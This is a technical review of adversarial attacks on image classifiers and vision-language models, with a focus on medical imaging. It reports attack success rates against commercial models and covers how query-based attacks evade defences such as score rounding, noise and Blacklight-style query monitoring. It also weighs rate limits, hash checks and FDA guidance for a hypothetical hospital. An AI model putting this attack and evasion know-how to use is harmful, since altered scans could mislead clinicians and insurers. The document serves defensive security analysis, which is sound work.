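M-Attack-V2 reduces noise in the surrogates' gradients. The attack compares random crops of the image, and the researchers found that the gradients from two overlapping crops are nearly at right angles, because a small shift changes how the surrogates divide the image into tiles. M-Attack-V2 therefore averages the gradients of ten crops at every step. If the crops' errors are unrelated, this cuts the variance to a tenth, but adding more crops doesn't remove any error they share.

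The table shows how often the target model described the altered image as the attacker intended.

| Target | 4 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 16 grey levels | 16 levels, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

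Each of the first three columns uses 100 pairs of images. GPT-6 Luna's result was 58% here but 76% in the paper's main comparison, which also used 100 pairs at 16 levels, so small differences between entries mean little. Claude Sonnet 5.5's result in the main comparison was 97%.

The criterion is lenient, because the attack counts as a success if a language model rates the reply's match to the target picture at 0.3 or higher. By the strictest measure, which requires all of the target's keywords, the attack succeeded on 20% of images with GPT-6 Astra.

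The same method worked on chest X-rays sent to older models, with success rates of 97% on GPT-4o, 95% on Gemini 2.5 and 83% on Claude 3.7. But the target images were everyday photographs. A clinician would be alarmed by a reply that describes a radiograph as a street scene, but might not notice the kind of small false detail that MedFocusLeak is designed to produce. The success rates therefore show that the image features transfer, but they don't show that an attacker can reliably make a model report a chosen diagnosis.

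### Queries, knowledge and reliability

A transfer attack needs no queries while the attacker builds the image, but it does take computing time. A lighter version of M-Attack-V2, with two crops per step, took about 24 seconds per image on one graphics card.

The attacker needs to know or guess what the target resembles, and an outsider cannot tell in advance which surrogate will matter. When Ghosh and colleagues removed the largest of their four CLIP models, the MTR on Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.04. Adding two more kinds of network to M-Attack-V2's surrogates raised its success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

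Sometimes the attacker can obtain part of the target system. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (2026) describes an attack on MedITok, which converts images into tokens for a version of the medical model LLaVA-Med. The attack used neither the questions nor the correct answers, yet only 1% of the model's answers stayed correct. Random changes with the same L-infinity bound did no harm. The test covered few images, but it suggests that building a product around a known public component can expose the whole system to attack.

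A query search needs no such knowledge. The attacker tests images on the target itself and can tell from the replies when the attack has succeeded, whereas a transfer attacker gets no feedback until the target processes the image. Given enough queries, the better query attacks changed well over 90% of labels on ordinary classifiers.

| Route | Queries while building the image | What the attacker needs | Feedback |
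|---|---|---|---|
| Query search | often hundreds, sometimes millions | scores or labels for the image | after every query |
| Transfer | none | a surrogate similar to the target | none before use |
| Hybrid | few if the surrogate is good | both | after every query |

### Using a surrogate to guide the queries

A hybrid attack takes its directions from a surrogate model and tests them on the target model. Like SimBA, the simplest version keeps a step only if it improves the attack, but it tries the surrogate's gradient instead of a random direction.

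By the square-root rule given earlier, a surrogate gradient that has cosine c with the target's gradient is as good as

q ≈ c² · d

random directions. For a 224×224 colour image, where d is 150,528, a cosine of only 0.1 is worth about 1,500 random patterns, and one of 0.02 is worth 60. The attacker gets this direction for one or two queries.

Random patterns can supplement the surrogate, because the squared cosines of directions at right angles roughly add up. With c = 0.1, the surrogate contributes 0.01 to the squared cosine and 50 random patterns add only 0.0003, which is hardly worth the queries. With c = 0.01, the surrogate contributes only 0.0001, less than the random patterns do. An attacker can test the surrogate's direction first and return to an ordinary search if it does not help.

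An attacker with several surrogates can search over the weights in a mixture of their gradients. With four surrogates, the attacker would vary four weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. Like the search over scanner settings in the ultrasound attacks, this search needs few queries but fails if no permitted mixture fools the target.

An attack can also start from a finished transfer image and query only to repair failures. Suppose 60% of transferred images work on the first query and the others need 400 more queries each. The median is then 1 query and the mean is 1 + 0.4 × 400 = 161. In practice the failures would tend to be the harder images, so a query count from an ordinary search could understate how many queries they need.

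The number of queries a surrogate would save in attacks on medical vision-language models is still unknown, because the MedGemma abstract describes only a low-frequency restriction and MedFocusLeak relies on its surrogates alone. Public models such as MedGemma would be obvious surrogates for products built on them, if later training has not changed their gradients too much.

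## Rounding, noise and monitoring of queries

A query-based attack depends on informative scores and on being able to submit many near-copies of one image. The model's operator can restrict both. Rounding or altering the scores makes each query less useful to the attacker, and monitoring can expose an attack while it is running. But hospitals rely on the same scores and also submit images that resemble each other.

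### Rounding the score

A two-class model with a standard logistic output converts its logit z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so a small change Δz in the logit moves the probability by about

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz

Rounding the score to two decimals hides larger logit changes when the model is confident. At p = 0.5, the slope of the score with respect to the logit is 0.25, so moving the score by 0.01 takes a logit change of 0.04. At p = 0.97, the slope is 0.029, and the same move takes a logit change of 0.34. A true score of 0.9999 appears as 1.00 until it falls below 0.995, which takes a logit change of 3.9.

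ZOO's probes are so small that the rounded score almost always stays the same. The pixel in the earlier example had a slope of 0.025. ZOO brightens and darkens it by 0.0001, so the two scores differ by 0.000005 and both round to 0.41. If a score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding boundaries, the chance that the two probes give different rounded scores is 1 in 2,000. Otherwise the estimated slope is zero, as it is when storing the image in an 8-bit file erases the probe.

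Random search takes much larger steps. With a bound of 0.05, Square Attack can switch a 50×50 square from 0.05 below the original brightness to 0.05 above it, which changes 2,500 pixels by 0.1 each. If the pixels have slopes of similar size but random sign, their effects partly cancel, and the total is typically 0.1 × √2,500 = 5 times the slope of one pixel. This is 25,000 times the effect of ZOO's pair of probes, which is only 0.0002 times that slope. Even if the average slope were 0.0025, a tenth of the slope in the example, the square would move the score by about 0.0125, usually enough to change the second decimal. The 3×3 squares used late in a run would move the score by only about 0.00075, so rounding would still hide most of them.

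Slope estimators can also use larger probes, but their estimates become less accurate. When Qin, Fan and colleagues raised NES's probe size on ImageNet from 0.01 to 0.05 in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), the attack's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can easily counter score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them. The arithmetic supports this for ZOO at its published probe size but not for Square Attack. Even with the coarsest rounding, an attacker still sees the label, and the breast ultrasound attack succeeded using only the label in a median of 170 queries.

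Rounding has little effect on honest users if the software compares the unrounded score with the threshold. If it rounds first, a score of 0.354 becomes 0.35 and no longer exceeds the 0.35 threshold in JF CXR-1's manual.

### Noise in the score

The operator can instead add a small random error to every score. Suppose the errors are independent, with standard deviation s. ZOO subtracts one noisy score from another and divides by 2h, so its slope estimate is off by

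(e₁ − e₂) / 2h

The variances of independent errors add, so e₁ − e₂ has a variance of 2s² and a standard deviation of √2 · s. Dividing by 2h gives the typical error in the slope:

s / (√2 · h)

With s = 0.001 and ZOO's h of 0.0001, the error is 7.1, about 280 times the example slope of 0.025, and the sign of the estimate is right only 50.1% of the time. Averaging repeated probes reduces the error, but the attacker would need 80,000 pairs, or 160,000 queries, to bring it down to the size of that slope.

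A larger probe removes most of this protection. The number of repeats needed is inversely proportional to the square of h, so eight pairs are enough at h = 0.01. Square Attack hardly needs repeats, because the noise in the difference between two scores is 0.0014 and the square in the example moves the score by 0.0125. To hide a change of that size, the operator would need s to be about 0.01. The same radiograph could then score 0.34 on one query and 0.36 on another, on either side of a threshold of 0.35.

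### Noise in the image

Qin and colleagues add the noise to the image instead, drawing new Gaussian noise for each query before the network processes it. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on α, the size of this noise divided by the size of the attacker's probe. For slope estimators, they prove an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with

(α + √2/2)²

The upper bound on the number of queries is about six times its noise-free value when the noise equals the probe, and about 860 times that value when the noise is 20 times the probe. But an upper bound does not show that an attacker needs that many queries, and *Dashed Line Defense* argues that a defence needs a lower bound.

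The experiments support the role of the ratio between the noise and the probe. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when both were 0.01. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work overestimated how well small noise defends against attacks. After testing eight query-based attacks, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) had concluded in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that small noise neutralises most such attacks.

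The table shows results from Qin and colleagues for an ImageNet ResNet-50, with noise of 0.02 (about five grey levels) and a budget of 10,000 queries. They tuned each attack's probe size and number of repeats against the defence. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Attack | Failures, no noise | Failures, with noise | Mean queries, no noise | Mean queries, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
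| NES | 0% | 24.5% | 1,032 | 3,042 |
| Bandits | 2% | 53.6% | 329 | 391 |
| SimBA | 28.1% | 61.2% | 1,235 | 825 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 10.1% | 77 | 82 |

Square Attack still succeeded on about 90% of images and needed hardly any more queries. In a separate ImageNet test with less tuning, sending each query ten times also cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% within the same query budget. For NES, the failure rate rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%, probably because the repeats left too few queries for further steps.

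The noise lowers accuracy for honest users, from 74.9% to 73.0% on the ResNet-50. A patient near the threshold could also get a different label when a clinician resubmits the same scan. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the network's hidden layers instead. They report little loss of accuracy and some protection against label-only attacks as well.

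### Scores that mislead the search

Sizhe Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed altering the scores so that progress looks like failure. Their defence, AAA, works on the margin, the gap between the two highest logits. It divides the possible margins into intervals 6 units wide and reverses the direction inside each one. In the lowest interval, a true margin L becomes

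reported margin = 6 − L

Suppose an attacker reduces the true margin from 4 to 3.5, but the reported margin rises from 2 to 2.5. A search that keeps only changes that lower the reported margin then discards a useful change. The reported margin stays positive, so the predicted class does not change.

On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8 grey levels and 2,500 queries, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1%. Accuracy under the same attack was 80.6% with AAA and 49.2% with random image noise. AAA does not protect against label-only or transfer attacks, because it barely changes the decision boundary.

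An attacker who suspects the reversal can search in the opposite direction. Sizhe Chen and colleagues anticipated this with a second version, in which the reported margin follows a sine curve. *Dashed Line Defense* later tested both versions against four variants of Square Attack, including one that changes direction whenever it stops making progress. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a WideResNet-50 still classified correctly after up to 2,500 queries. Before the attacks, the undefended network classified all of them correctly.

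| Defence | No attack | Standard Square Attack | Most damaging variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Image noise of 0.02 | 95.8% | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, straight reversal | 100% | 73.4% | 22.2% |
| AAA, sine curve | 100% | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| Dashed line | 100% | 72.3% | 60.9% |

AAA's straight reversal did much better than image noise against the standard attack, but far worse once the attacker adapted. The sine version was about level with image noise against the standard attack and also fell behind once the attacker adapted. The last row is the paper's own defence, which divides each interval into narrow bands. The reported margin rises with the true margin in one band and falls in the next, so neither search direction is reliable.

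The paper proves a limit for a version that picks the rule at random. If the true margin starts at 6 or more and each step changes it by less than 1, the standard search succeeds at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time, even with unlimited queries. Square Attack's standard search succeeded on 28% of photographs against the banded version, probably because its steps are larger than the theorem allows. The four variants are only a sample of what an attacker might try, so 60.9% is not a guaranteed minimum.

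### What altered scores do to calibration

A diagnostic score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients who score 0.30 have the disease. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error: they group predictions by confidence, then average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Sizhe Chen and colleagues measured a calibration error of 3.52% for the undefended network, 6.32% with image noise and 2.46% with AAA.

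Image noise made calibration worse, and AAA appeared to improve it. But AAA includes a standard recalibration step, which divides all the logits by a constant fitted on separate images. The undefended network seems not to have had this step, so the improvement may come from the recalibration rather than from the rest of the defence.

AAA can also combine misleading margins with sensible probabilities only because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. It can fix the gap between the top two logits and then adjust the other eight until the top probability is right. In a two-class model the margin alone determines the probability, so a margin altered to mislead the attacker also makes the reported probability wrong.

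If a tuberculosis model's true score for a patient is 0.41, "no tuberculosis" leads by a margin of log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. AAA's reversal would turn this margin into 5.64, which corresponds to a score of 0.004. The predicted class would stay the same, but if the clinic's threshold for further tests is 0.35 rather than 0.5, a patient who needed those tests would no longer get them. A developer could align the intervals with the clinic's threshold, but the reversal would still change the order of the patients on each side of it, so a worklist sorted by score could put some of the most urgent cases last.

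The banded defence has a similar problem. With its published settings, a two-class model would output 99.7% for a true margin of 5.8 and 50.8% for a true margin of 5.9, although the true probability is 99.7% in both cases. Two nearly identical radiographs of one patient could therefore get very different scores. *Dashed Line Defense* recommends stronger settings only where exact scores matter less, which rules out most diagnostic uses.

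### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Monitoring can leave honest users' scores intact, and it also works against label-only attacks. In stateful detection, the operator records past queries and looks for series of near-copies. Most detectors of adversarial images instead examine one image at a time. According to *AdvQDet* (2024), they were mostly designed for white-box attacks and cannot detect the intermediate queries of a black-box search.

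Steven Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an early detector of this type for CIFAR-10. A small network converts each image into 256 numbers and is trained to give similar numbers to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of the same image. For every new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the operator closes the account. The three researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would cause an alarm if they arrived in random order.

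Of the two targeted label-only attacks tested, the label-only version of NES took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 alarms. The Boundary Attack, which starts from an image of the target class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, took 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Both attacks eventually succeeded, but they needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

Both results amount to about 51 queries per alarm. This is almost the fastest the detector can respond, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and can clear its record after each alarm. It would therefore miss an attack that finishes within 50 queries. The illustrated attack on fatty liver took about 21 queries, and DPAttack changed the labels of 30% to 55% of ImageNet photographs within 50.

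The record is also sensitive. Steven Chen and colleagues warn that storing users' images for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they store the 256 numbers instead. In a hospital, even those numbers would come from patients' scans.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

Huiying Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced the similarity network with a fingerprint made of hashes. A hash function turns a piece of data into a number that reveals almost nothing about the data but is always the same for the same input. Blacklight processes each image in four steps:

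1. Round the pixel values to coarse levels, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values (50 for ImageNet).
3. Hash each run together with a secret value that only the operator knows.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the fingerprint.

A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so it has 3,053 runs. Changing one value enough to survive the rounding alters at most 20 runs, or 0.7% of the total. On average, this changes about a third of a hash out of the 50 in the fingerprint, so the two fingerprints nearly always match almost completely. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with any stored fingerprint. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign images.

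The detector compares queries across all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. In tests with five attack methods and four image collections, it detected every attack, mostly after two to six queries. The Boundary Attack took longer to detect, with an average of up to 40 queries. When the operator rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. To save storage, the operator can delete the fingerprints every day or two.

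Later attacks have nevertheless evaded such detectors, including Blacklight, as Lee and colleagues report.

### Follow-up scans and false alarms

Every similarity threshold is a compromise between catching attack queries and avoiding false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attack queries a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false alarm rate. The compromise is easier when the images in legitimate queries differ widely, as CIFAR-10 photographs do.

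Hospital images differ much less from one another. A radiographer may repeat a blurred exposure, a patient in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day, and neighbouring frames of an ultrasound clip are almost identical. Plain backgrounds add to the similarity. Huiying Li and colleagues used longer runs for handwritten digits because of their large black backgrounds, and many scans also have wide dark margins.

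Researchers tested the detectors described here on photographs, digits, traffic signs and camera footage, not on hospital queries. The footage is the closest substitute for those queries. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight series of 50 images and counted how many out of 100 series it flagged. They also tested a version of Blacklight tuned for overall accuracy and their own new detector. Each table cell gives the result for CIFAR-10, then for ImageNet.

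| Series of 50 images | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| One image with random noise | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With default settings, Blacklight treated almost every series of camera stills as an attack. Tuning removed the false alarms, but Blacklight then missed about half of the attacks. If a hospital used the default settings and rejected flagged queries, a patient's follow-up scan might get no automated reading. The 2019 scheme closes accounts, so one false alarm could cut off the whole hospital.

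The new detector avoids most of this by also checking the scores. It first uses a loose threshold to collect similar queries, then tests whether each score depends on the ones before it. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier results, so the scores tend to drift in one direction. The scores of the camera stills fluctuated without drifting. The detector uses the model's internal scores, so it can still work when users see only rounded scores or labels.

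It needs at least 15 similar queries before it can run the second test, and on average it identified attacks after 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, which is too slow for the shortest attacks. It raised no false alarms in 100 series, but the true rate could still be up to about 3%. The paper reports an average false positive rate of 6% in a mixed stream of ImageNet queries, but it defines this as a share of the flagged queries, so the figure is not comparable with the 0.1% in the 2019 study.

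Medical images could cause false alarms in the second test, although camera stills did not. As pneumonia clears, a patient's score may fall steadily over two weeks of daily X-rays. In an ultrasound clip, the score may rise and fall smoothly as the operator moves the probe across a lesion. Both series contain similar images whose scores depend on the previous ones, so either could trigger the alarm. *Dashed Line Defense* cites two more detectors from 2025, one that traces the provenance of queries and another that analyses how an attacker updates them.

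### Checking each scan on its own

Query monitoring has nothing to compare when an attacker uses a finished universal pattern or a transferred image, so the operator has to examine the scan itself. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) tests such a method on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. The method adds slight random noise to each image and compares the model's predictions before and after. The noise barely affects an ordinary scan but disrupts an adversarial change, so a large shift in the prediction suggests an attack.

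Across three networks and four white-box attacks, the method detected 94.8% of altered images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The study did not test images from query-based attacks or from attacks designed to withstand the noise. At 100 scans a day, the method would raise about three false alarms a day. If one scan in 10,000 were altered, only about one alarm in 320 would be genuine.

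## What a query limit does in a clinical deployment

A rate limit caps the number of queries that a service accepts from one account, device or study in a given time. It is simpler than monitoring, which works only if the operator can tell an attack from ordinary work. How much the limit hinders an attacker depends on where the model runs and who can send it images.

In a hypothetical hospital reading service, a classifier checks about 400 chest radiographs a day, which arrive automatically from ten X-ray machines in the hospital and its outlying clinics. Sixty staff members can also upload images by hand through a web page, for example when a patient brings a scan from elsewhere.

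### Where the model runs

Most hospitals keep scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where radiologists open them. The imaging machines and the archive exchange files in a standard format called DICOM, which attaches a patient identifier and a study number to each image. A study is one examination, such as a chest X-ray with a front and a side view. The table shows typical arrangements, although products differ.

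| Where the model runs | Who can submit an image | What usually comes back | Who holds the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the image archive | X-ray machines, and staff who can add images | a flag, score or marked copy next to the scan | the hospital |
| On a separate hospital server | the archive, and whoever administers the server | the same | the hospital, sometimes the same administrator |
| On the vendor's computers | anyone with an account | a score, heatmap or mask | the vendor |
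| In a public app | anyone who installs it | often a risk category or advice | the vendor |

Dietrich and McShannon point out that a cloud platform may let low-privilege accounts query the model, and may let outsiders do so if it is public. If a model is linked to the archive, staff may also be able to query it indirectly through routine work. In the hypothetical service, anyone using that route needs permission to add images and to see the results. If the archive shows only a flag, they can mount only a label-only attack, while a colleague who uses the web page might see a score.

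A query limit also needs a log that distinguishes a repeated transfer from an altered image. The audit messages defined in the DICOM standard record who sent a study, from where and to where, but not whether its pixels differ from those in an earlier copy, so the reading service would need to keep a separate record.

### Days, accounts and queries

The time an attack takes under a daily limit is

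days = queries / (accounts × daily limit)

The table applies this to one account, using query counts from the earlier sections. Those counts come from experiments on other models and images, so the times do not predict how long an attack on the chest X-ray classifier would take.

| Attack | Queries | Limit of 100 a day | Limit of 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound, label-only, median | 170 | 2 days | less than a day |
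| Thyroid ultrasound, full budget | 500 | 5 days | less than a day |
| SimBA on photographs, untargeted mean | 1,665 | 17 days | less than a day |
| Universal pattern, *You Only Query Once* | 40,000 | 1.1 years | 4 days |
| ZOO, full untargeted run | 384,000 | 10.5 years | 38 days |
| ZOO, bagel to grand piano | 3.9 million | 107 years | 1.1 years |
| Universal skin pattern, maximum | 10 million | 274 years | 2.7 years |

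A limit of 100 queries a day rules out ZOO in practice, since the vendor would probably replace the model long before the search ended. It barely delays the breast ultrasound attack, which succeeds on about 84% of images within 400 queries, or four days. Counting failures, that attack averaged 330 queries per image, so one account could alter about 110 images a year under this limit, or 30 a day under the higher one.

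A daily limit doesn't control how fast queries are sent within a day. If the count resets at midnight, an attacker can send 100 queries just before and 70 just after, finishing a 170-query search within minutes. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this.

In an emergency, an attacker who has to search for a change to a particular scan may be too slow even if the search takes only a few minutes. The service analyses a new radiograph soon after the exposure, and the doctors may act before the search finishes. A clinic preparing an insurance claim has no such deadline because it can choose when to submit the image.

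The hospital can't set the query limit below what legitimate use requires. Suppose the archive sends all its radiographs through one account, normally 400 a day but up to 600 on the busiest days. A daily limit of 600 leaves room for 200 extra queries on an ordinary day, which is enough for the median breast ultrasound attack. A full ZOO run at 200 queries a day would still take more than five years.

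The hospital also has to decide what happens at the limit. If the service refuses the 601st image, that image may show a collapsed lung, and an attacker could use up the allowance to cause such refusals. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends weighing benefits against risks before a security event interrupts a device's normal function. The service could keep analysing images from the hospital's own machines while it suspends manual uploads and alerts someone.

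### Counting by account, machine or study

A limit per account is easy to enforce, but an attacker can get around it by using more accounts. At 100 queries per account per day, an attacker needs 128 accounts to finish a 384,000-query run in 30 days, and two accounts to finish a 170-query run in one day.

A per-device limit counts the images from each X-ray machine or computer, whichever account sends them. The ten machines in the reading service average 40 images a day each, so a daily limit of 100 would still allow about 60 false images per machine. The limit works only if the service can verify which device sent an image. By default, a DICOM device identifies itself by a short name that another computer can copy. Digital certificates make that much harder, and the FDA recommends strong cryptographic authentication for a device's communications.

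A per-study limit is the most useful of these against a search on one patient's image. A chest examination usually produces one or two images, and the archive normally forwards each of them once. A study can legitimately lead to more submissions when a radiographer repeats a blurred exposure, a transfer fails, someone corrects the patient's details, or the vendor reruns old scans after an update. These events might explain five submissions, but are very unlikely to explain 170.

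Comparing the pixels helps distinguish the attack from ordinary repeats. A repeated transfer contains the same pixels, and a repeated exposure shows the patient in a slightly different position. The attack sends 170 images with different pixels but with the patient in exactly the same position. If the X-ray machine's records show only one or two exposures for that examination, the machine can't have produced all 170 images.

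An attacker who can edit the file can get around a per-study limit by giving every altered copy a new study number. The service can counter this by accepting only studies that match an order in the hospital's appointment system. With a limit of five submissions per study, the attacker would then need 34 genuine orders to make 170 queries. Images from other hospitals have no local order, so manual uploads would need stricter controls, such as a small daily allowance or approval by a second person.

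Limiting queries per study works less well for ultrasound. The Stanford thyroid collection that Dietrich and McShannon used has 17,412 frames from 192 nodules, an average of 91 per clip. A service that analyses every frame must accept about 91 queries from an ordinary examination, and more from a long one. A limit high enough for long examinations could also allow a 170-query attack.

A per-study query limit also works poorly against a universal pattern if the attacker uses each image only once, as the 40,000-query search in *You Only Query Once* did with everyday photographs. A limit of five submissions per study would not affect such a search, although at 400 radiographs a day the reading service would take 100 days to supply enough images. The skin-lesion search submitted each image thousands of times and would reach the limit almost immediately.

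### When the limit does not apply

If the hospital runs the classifier on its own server, an administrator may be able to copy the software to another computer and query it there as fast as the hardware allows. At the speed ZOO's developers reached on their graphics card, 10 million queries would take less than nine hours. A licence check on the vendor's server might stop the copy from working, but a limit inside the copied software is weaker because the attacker controls the computer.

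The attacker may also query the same model through another hospital, a demonstration account or a public app, where the limit might be looser. The reading service would not see those queries. A cloud vendor could compare activity across customers, but a vendor whose customers run the software locally might have no record of the queries.

Someone who steals the model files can compute the gradient directly and needs no queries to the service. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* concludes from its attack on answer scores that keeping the files secret is not enough, and it recommends monitoring the signals that a model exposes. But no usable query limit could block a transferred image or a finished universal pattern, because each needs only the single query that the patient's care requires anyway.

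### Who would gain from an altered scan

The best-known account of motive, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), starts from medical billing in the United States, where providers want to maximise payments and insurers want to minimise them. Some providers already bill for a more expensive service than the one they performed, which is called upcoding. The paper puts total medical fraud at $250 billion. Insurers use software to look for suspicious claims, so anyone who can mislead it has something to gain.

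Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier rates its photograph as probable melanoma. A fraudulent clinic could alter a photograph of a harmless mole until the classifier gives it that rating. The clinic takes the photograph and is entitled to submit it, so it doesn't have to break into any computer system. It also wants the classifier to find disease, and the universal patterns worked in that direction on every network.

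It is less clear whether the clinic could make enough queries. If it can query the insurer's classifier only by filing claims, testing 170 versions of one mole image would take 170 claims, and each might return only an approval or refusal. The fraud becomes much easier if the insurer uses a commercial product that the clinic can also buy, because the clinic could then run the search on its own copy and file one claim.

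Finlayson and colleagues also describe motives that are harder to condemn. A doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid might add selected phrases or billing codes to the record to get past an insurer's risk score. If a regulator uses an algorithm to measure the result of a drug trial, the company testing the drug might add adversarial noise to the images taken after treatment. The company would hold every image for months, and if it also had a copy of the algorithm, no query limit would apply.

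They argue that borderline cases are especially attractive to attackers because experts may disagree about the right diagnosis, so a reviewer can't easily prove that the output is wrong. Attacking these cases may also take fewer queries, since images close to the decision boundary tend to need fewer. A chest X-ray with an uncertain shadow therefore suits an attacker better than a clearly healthy one.

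Harming a patient is a weaker motive. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," Finlayson says in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019). The *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019) answers "Nowhere close!" when asked whether adversarial attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. Adversarial attacks are one of many ways medical models can fail.

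### Getting the altered image into the record

In the invented hospital, the attacker must find an adversarial image and also substitute it for the real radiograph before the classifier analyses it. If the attacker changes only the copy sent to the classifier, the radiologist still sees the original. If the attacker changes the archived copy, both the classifier and the radiologist receive the altered image, but the radiologist may still reach the right diagnosis because the change is small.

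Someone with that much access usually has easier options. Without querying the model, they could swap two patients' scans, change the name on a file, edit the classifier's result or move its threshold. Swapped scans could also mislead the radiologist, which an adversarial change is not meant to do. An adversarial image has an advantage mainly where someone checks that the scan belongs to the right patient but trusts the software's reading of it.

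Finlayson and colleagues expect fraud to begin with simpler methods than adversarial changes. In their version of the mole example, the clinic first submits a photograph of another patient's mole, and makes adversarial changes only after the insurer starts checking whose mole it is. Before making adversarial changes, the clinic could also try holding the camera at an angle that changes the result. This is hard to call fraud because a dermatologist may hold a camera at any angle.

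One suggested defence doesn't depend on counting queries. The camera or scanner computes a hash of the file at the moment of capture and stores it securely. The hospital computes the hash again before the classifier analyses the image. If even one pixel has changed, the two values differ. This check would detect an adversarial image transferred from another model or an image altered with a universal pattern, as well as one produced by a long search.

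If the reading service accepted only images with a matching hash, it would also refuse the altered copies that the attacker needs to submit during the search, leaving the attacker with no usable queries on that service, whatever the daily limit. But ordinary processing, such as compression or conversion to 8 bits, changes the hash too, so the hospital would have to compare hashes before those steps or record a new hash after each one. The method doesn't cover scans from hospitals that store no hashes. It also can't detect changes made before capture, such as a tilted camera or unusual ultrasound settings.

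### Documented incidents

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found such advanced attacks in health care. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews real cases of evasion, in which someone designs an input to fool a model. Its main examples come from face recognition and the detection of fraudulent web pages and malware, and none is from medical imaging.

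The attackers in these cases mostly used simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the image model in a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimisation. This supports the view that someone who wants to mislead medical software would try ordinary tampering first.

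Criminals attack hospitals, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) calls health care a favourite target. But the incidents FDA cites in its guidance differ from black-box attacks on classifiers. They include the WannaCry ransomware, which locked hospital systems around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Attackers can make money from ransomware without knowing anything about a diagnostic model.

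The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. A hospital notices ransomware at once, but a successful adversarial image looks like an ordinary scan with a wrong reading. Device makers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, but they could easily record such a reading as a normal error. Someone would have to compare the image with an untouched original to discover the attack.

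### What US guidance asks for

US law sets cybersecurity requirements for medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. When manufacturers apply to sell such a device, they must show that they have processes to keep it reasonably secure. The FDA's nonbinding 2026 guidance explains how they might do so and covers both AI and cloud services.

Several of the guidance's recommended controls would help the reading service. Devices should authenticate users, give each user only the access their job requires, and log suspicious events such as unusual traffic. They should also verify that incoming data has not changed and that values lie within safe ranges. Adversarial radiographs sent during a query search may pass the range check because they are valid files with normal brightness values. According to the guidance, verifying a file's integrity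 does not show that its contents are valid. The recommended controls do not include a limit on queries.

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an FDA draft published in January 2025, directly addresses evasion. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their security testing fits the model's risks, and to include at least penetration testing and fuzz testing. A penetration tester tries to break into the system and might use a query attack. Fuzz testing sends malformed files to see whether the software fails, so it would probably miss adversarial images, which are well formed.

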